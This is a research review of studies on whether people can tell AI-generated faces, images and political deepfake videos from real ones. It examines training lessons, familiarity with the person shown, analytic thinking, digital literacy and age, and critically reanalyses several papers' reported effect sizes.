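*AI Synthesised Faces*, by McGuire, Nightingale and Taylor, reports discouraging preliminary results from teaching people about artifacts and testing them on GAN and diffusion faces. Trained people were right 62% of the time and untrained people 55%, but their sensitivity (d') scores of 0.34 and 0.26 did not differ significantly. The clearest change was in response bias (C), which was 0.01 without training and −0.56 with it, a shift toward answering "synthetic". These figures are consistent with a test in which two-thirds of the faces were synthetic, where that shift alone would raise accuracy. With equal numbers of real and synthetic faces, the same d' and C scores would give accuracy of about 56% with training and 55% without.

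Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of a benefit in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*. They gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute talk on five kinds of error in synthetic images, including strange anatomy, waxy textures and impossible shadows. The test images showed people in portraits, full-length shots and groups, and the synthetic ones came from diffusion models available in 2024. Half the analysts judged image set A before the talk and set B afterwards, and the other half judged the sets in the opposite order.

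Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%, but a better estimate from their own figures is about 5.5 points. Analysts who began with set A improved by about 1 point and those who began with set B by about 10, which averages to about 5.5. The reported 9 points is the difference between the two improvements. Training should contribute equally to both, so subtracting one from the other removes its effect and leaves mainly the difference in difficulty between the sets.

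The same problem affects the paper's most striking claim, that training mainly helped analysts recognize real photographs. The reported gain for real images is 14.2 points, but averaging the two groups gives only about 3 points for real images and 8 for synthetic ones. A reported 40-point gain on portraits comes from the same kind of subtraction. In the paper's separate analysis, which does average over the two orders, d' rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), with a small, non-significant shift towards answering "AI-generated". The talk therefore seems to have produced a real but modest improvement, unless some of it came from practice. The researchers did not test the analysts again later.

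Lessons designed for different generators can also contradict one another. Rehman and colleagues told trainees that an asymmetrical face might be synthetic, but Dawel's team found that synthetic faces tend to be more symmetrical than real ones. DISCERN-AI tells people to ignore smooth skin, whereas Kamali and colleagues taught analysts to look for waxy or plastic textures. Each piece of advice may suit the images it was designed for, but someone who applies it to images from another generator could do worse than with no advice.

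*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) likewise warns that cues from GAN faces may not carry over to newer systems. It tested people on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, both available in July 2025, but did not train them. It would make sense to test DISCERN-AI and Dawel's method on faces like these next.

### When viewers know the face

A synthetic picture of a celebrity has to look like that person, so it cannot drift far towards an average face. Viewers might instead judge it by comparing it with their memory of the person or with other photographs. Kramer and colleagues tested both comparisons in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, using ChatGPT images of 100 celebrities.

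When 115 people saw one picture at a time, with the celebrity's name, they were right 52% of the time, which was no better than chance. Familiarity helped a little. The researchers' model predicts that accuracy on real photographs would rise from 59% for the least familiar celebrities to 79% for the most familiar, but that accuracy on synthetic pictures would fall from 34% to 29%. People who knew a face well were therefore more willing to accept pictures of it as real, including synthetic ones.

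A second group of 127 people saw each picture between two photographs labelled as real. Their accuracy was 58%, and their d' was 0.46, compared with 0.10 in the first group. They caught more of the synthetic pictures than the first group did (about 56% compared with 32%) but recognized fewer of the real ones (62% compared with 70%).

In practice, people often cannot be sure that the other pictures they find are genuine. Kramer and colleagues therefore showed another 120 people three unlabelled pictures of each celebrity and asked which one, if any, was synthetic. The participants were right 41% of the time. That is better than the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four possible answers, but always answering "all real" would have scored 50%, because half of the sets contained no synthetic picture. When there was a synthetic picture, participants picked it out a third of the time.

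## Analytic thinking, age and digital literacy in judging deepfake videos and images

Viewers of a deepfake of a politician can judge whether the politician would really say such a thing, as well as whether the face looks real. Psychologists have therefore tested whether people who habitually reason things through detect more deepfakes, and whether interest in politics, age and experience with technology also affect detection. Much of this research compares people without training them, so it is hard to tell which difference between them explains who detects more deepfakes.

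### Analytic thinking and a deepfake of Boris Johnson

Appel and Prietzel (2022), in *The detection of political deepfakes*, ran three preregistered studies with German participants. They started from the theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slower, more effortful one that can correct it. People who rely on intuition will tend to miss any clues in a deepfake, such as odd lip movements or an implausible message.

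Analytic thinking is the habit of checking a first intuition by reasoning before answering. Appel and Prietzel measured it with seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

In Study 1, 199 people watched a deepfake in which Boris Johnson, then UK prime minister, appears to endorse his opponent Jeremy Corbyn. The instructions did not mention fakes, but when participants wrote down what had gone through their minds, 82 (41%) stated or suspected that the video was fake. Each extra correct answer on the reasoning test multiplied the odds of noticing by 1.23 (p = 0.013). If people with an average score of four had a 41% chance of noticing, those with two correct answers would have about a 32%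 chance and those with six about 51%. Each step on a five-point scale of interest in politics multiplied the odds by 1.49 (p = 0.025).

In Study 2, 233 new participants learned that computers can manipulate videos, then rated the Johnson video and a deepfake of Barack Obama from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated). For the Johnson video, the rating rose by 0.13 with each correct answer on the reasoning test (p = 0.026), a difference of about 0.9 points between a score of zero and a perfect score. For the Obama video, the increase was only 0.02 (p = 0.84), and test scores were not significantly linked to the average of the two ratings either. However, the estimates are imprecise, and a rough calculation suggests that they do not differ significantly from each other, so analytic thinking may matter about equally for both videos. Interest in politics predicted neither rating.

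Study 3 measured belief in false news, which may have little to do with detecting deepfakes. Its 445 participants read an invented news item about a leaked video, which Johnson had supposedly recorded when his Brexit negotiations seemed to be failing and then decided not to release. Half of them watched the deepfake first. Everyone then rated the news item's accuracy on a seven-point scale, but did not judge whether the video was real. Belief in the item was 0.14 points lower for each standard deviation increase in reasoning score (p = 0.045) and 0.40 points lower for each standard deviation increase in political interest. Watching the deepfake did not significantly affect belief or either of these associations.

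A more serious limitation of Studies 1 and 2 is that every video was fake. Without a false-alarm rate, they cannot show whether people with high reasoning scores are better at telling real videos from fake ones or just more suspicious. These people may also have understood the English soundtrack better. Appel and Prietzel note that their results rest largely on the Johnson video, and its message was unusually implausible.

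### Adding real speeches

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 people, mostly using speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The researchers gave a reasoning test only to the 501 people in the first experiment, who each judged up to 32 speeches, half of them real and half fabricated, in formats ranging from a transcript to a video with sound.

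Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points for each correct answer on the three-question reasoning test (95% interval 1.2 to 3.0), so people with three correct answers were about 6 points more accurate than people with none. Greater suspicion could hardly explain this, because there were equal numbers of real and fabricated speeches, and people who called more of them fabricated would lose about as many correct answers as they gained. The result is better evidence than Appel and Prietzel's that analytic thinking goes with better discernment, although Groh and colleagues do not report accuracy gains separately for real and fabricated speeches. The effect is small compared with that of format. People were right 57% of the time with transcripts and 86% with videos that had sound.

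The fifth experiment, with 200 people, resembled Appel and Prietzel's Study 1 but included real speeches. Participants wrote down what came to mind, without being asked whether the speeches were authentic. They expressed suspicion about 32% of the deepfake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.1. Unprompted suspicion can therefore be fairly accurate. But these participants did not take a reasoning test, so the experiment cannot show whether analytic thinkers' extra suspicion is equally accurate.

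A correlation also does not show that urging people to think harder would help. Appel and Prietzel describe an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which people judged eight deepfakes and eight original videos of unknown actors. Neither a warning about the harm deepfakes can do nor payment for correct answers improved their accuracy.

### What was said and how it looked

In Appel and Prietzel's Study 2, people with higher reasoning scores were more likely to say that the content of the Johnson video had made them suspicious, but no more likely to cite technical flaws.

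Plohl, Smrke and colleagues (2026), in *The Psychology of Deception*, report a similar pattern using a questionnaire they developed to measure trust in a deepfake's content, including its source, separately from trust in its presentation, such as the voice and lip movements. They tested it on 733 people in English, Italian and Slovene samples. People who scored higher on reflective thinking or media literacy trusted the content less, but their trust in the presentation was no different.

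Content is often a weak clue, as the 57% accuracy with transcripts suggests. Groh and colleagues balanced speeches that matched the politician's known views with speeches that did not, so an implausible message was much less informative than in the Johnson deepfake. In their second experiment, the real video that people misjudged most often was a recording of Obama, caught by an open microphone, speaking to the Russian politician Dmitry Medvedev. The most successful deepfake showed Trump talking about his respect for women.

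Appel and Prietzel expect content and context to matter more as technical flaws disappear. Groh and colleagues' results suggest that the flaws are becoming less useful for detection. People identified 83% of the deepfakes that used a voice actor but only 72% of those that used a computer-generated copy of the politician's voice. However, a forger can also write a plausible script. In another experiment by Plohl's team, 44% to 60% of people identified deepfakes with out-of-character messages and poor technical quality, but only 31% to 37% identified those with in-character messages and good technical quality. Because the videos differed in both respects, the experiment does not show how much the message contributed.

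Political interest might help by giving people the knowledge to judge whether a message is plausible, but political loyalty could bias that judgment. Solomon, Madsen and Zulato (2025), in *Unmasking political deception*, showed 261 people either real campaign speeches by Biden and Trump or deepfakes of the two men, including one of Trump delivering Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Authenticity ratings did not differ significantly between the real and fake speeches, but political affiliation strongly predicted the ratings. The rating scale included questions about trust in the speaker, so it may have measured people's opinion of the politician more than their belief that the video was real.

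### Five digital literacy lessons

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five digital literacy interventions, which are short lessons or exercises meant to help people judge what they see online. The researchers randomly assigned 1,200 US adults to one of the five interventions or to a control group with no lesson, and analyzed the results of 1,112.

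- **Text tips** described five kinds of error: faulty anatomy, an overly perfect look, objects that could not work, impossible shadows or reflections, and culturally implausible scenes.
- **Illustrated tips** added an example image to each description.
- **The game** gave people 30 seconds to click on the error in each example and awarded points for finding it.
- **Feedback alone** had people judge five real and five fake images and told them after each one whether they were right, without any tips.
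- **The explanation** was a paragraph about how image generators learn from millions of pictures.

Everyone then judged 10 deepfake images and 5 real ones. The images showed everyday scenes, political events and portraits, and half of the deepfakes had gone viral. Geissler and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a second sample, this time registering their plans in advance, and analyzed results from 561 people.

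| Lesson | Main study: deepfakes correct | Main study: real images correct | Main study: d' | Second study: deepfakes correct | Second study: real images correct | Second study: d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 1.28 | 68.5% | 83.3% | 1.45 |
| Text tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 1.44 | 79.8% | 77.7% | 1.59 |
| Illustrated tips | 74.3% | 80.0% | 1.49 | 81.1% | 83.1% | 1.84 |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 1.30 | 77.7% | 74.8% | 1.43 |
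| Feedback alone | 60.0% | 84.3% | 1.26 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 1.54 |
| Explanation | 64.5% | 84.0% | 1.37 | 71.8% | 80.2% | 1.43 |

The d' columns are again approximate. In the main study, only the two types of tips significantly improved deepfake detection, by 7.5 percentage points for text tips and 13 for illustrated tips. In the second study, the game also significantly improved detection.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons improved detection without making people more skeptical of real images, but their tests do not rule out an increase in skepticism. They tested whether any change in accuracy on real images was smaller than 5 points, and the results were inconclusive for every lesson in the main study. With illustrated tips, accuracy on real images was 4 points lower than in the control group, and the 98% interval ran from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 1.

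If the 4-point loss is real, greater suspicion accounts for most of the reported 13-point gain in deepfakes identified. With the control group's criterion and the d' of the illustrated-tips group, people would have identified about 65% of the deepfakes, only 4 points more than the control group. The second study is more encouraging, because illustrated tips raised d' by 0.39 with almost no loss on real images. Both studies point to better discernment, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

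The game's apparent success in the second study seems to come only from making players more suspicious. Out of every hundred images of each kind, players caught 9 more deepfakes than the control group, but also rejected between 8 and 9 more real images. The game showed people only fake examples, as did Chen's artifact lessons, after which accuracy on real faces fell.

The same problem could produce even larger gains when a test contains few real items. Groh and colleagues mention an experiment with 94 people in which media literacy training raised accuracy by 24 points. The test used 25 deepfake videos and only 4 real ones, so anyone who called every video fake would have scored 86%.

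Nightingale and Farid's trainees received both a tutorial and feedback, so their experiment could not separate the effects of the two. Geissler's studies each included a group that received only feedback, and ten rounds of it produced no significant improvement in either study. More rounds might help. In Groh's first experiment, which gave feedback after every speech, accuracy rose by 0.12 points per speech, or nearly 4 points over 32 speeches. It did not rise significantly in the second and third experiments, which gave no feedback. But in the fourth, people got better at telling a politician's voice from an actor's, also without feedback.

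### What remained after two weeks

About 70% of Geissler's participants returned two weeks later and judged a new set of images. In the main study, no group was significantly better than the control group at identifying deepfakes. The illustrated-tips group scored 68.4% and the control group 63.5%, so some benefit may have remained. If scores varied as much as in the first session, a rough 95% interval for the difference is −1 to +10 percentage points.

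In the second study, the illustrated-tips group still scored significantly higher (77.5% vs. 68.9%). It was 3 points less accurate on real images, but that difference was inconclusive. In both studies, the group's advantage in d' shrank by more than half, from 0.21 to 0.08 in the main study and from 0.39 to 0.16 in the second. Illustrated tips may therefore have a lasting effect, but it is probably small.

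The lessons had even less reliable effects on what people said they would share. In the main study, the control group was willing to share 15% of the images it had correctly identified as deepfakes, compared with 6% in the illustrated-tips group. This difference was no longer significant after two weeks, and the second study found no significant reduction.

### Prior digital literacy

Geissler and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own digital experience. Of the five ratings, only experience with search engines predicted success with deepfake images. Each step up the scale was associated with an increase of about 2 percentage points. Knowledge of deepfakes, practice in detecting them, and experience with reverse image search or image generators did not predict success. But several of the ratings overlapped so much that the researchers warn against relying on the significance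 tests. People may also be poor judges of their own knowledge.

People who spent more time on social media identified slightly fewer deepfakes, with a drop of about half a percentage point for each additional hour a day. Plohl and colleagues found that people who got their news from social media more often put more trust in the content of deepfakes. Neither result shows that social media causes the difference.

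Geissler and colleagues also gave participants a three-question reasoning test but do not report whether the scores predicted accuracy, so their study neither supports nor contradicts the earlier findings on analytic thinking.

### Age and familiarity with the technology

The evidence on age is mixed. Plohl and colleagues found that older people trusted both the content and the presentation of deepfakes more. In Groh's fifth experiment, people in their thirties voiced suspicion about 43% of the fabricated speeches, compared with 31% for those in their twenties, 25% for those in their fifties and 20% for those aged 60 or over. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and some of the age groups were small, with only 24 people in their fifties. They also did not report figures by age for real speeches, so older people may have been worse at detecting fakes or less inclined to voice suspicion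 about any speech.

Geissler and colleagues found no significant link between age and how well people identified deepfake images. After adjustment for the lesson people received and other characteristics, a 65-year-old would score about 1 percentage point lower than a 25-year-old, with a 95% interval from 5 points lower to 3 points higher. In the control group alone, the older person would score an estimated 9 points lower, but the interval was much wider, from 19 points lower to 1 point higher, so older people without training could be at a disadvantage. These estimates cover only deepfakes, not real images.

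If older people do detect fewer deepfakes, the reason could be that they are less familiar with the technology. In Plohl's results, only age and knowledge of deepfakes were related to trust in a deepfake's presentation, and people who knew more trusted it slightly less. However, separate correlations cannot show whether age would still matter among people with equal knowledge of deepfakes. Geissler's results cannot show this either, because the researchers analyzed age and digital literacy in separate models. Their older participants were also members of an online recruitment site, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than many people their age. This could have hidden a difference that exists in the wider population.

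In an exploratory analysis, the game improved detection of deepfakes more for older participants than for younger ones. Geissler and colleagues suggest that game elements made the practice more engaging for older people. But this was one of 35 comparisons between lessons and personal characteristics, so it could be due to chance. Older players may also have become only more suspicious, rather than better at telling real from fake, since the game made people more suspicious of real images in the second study.
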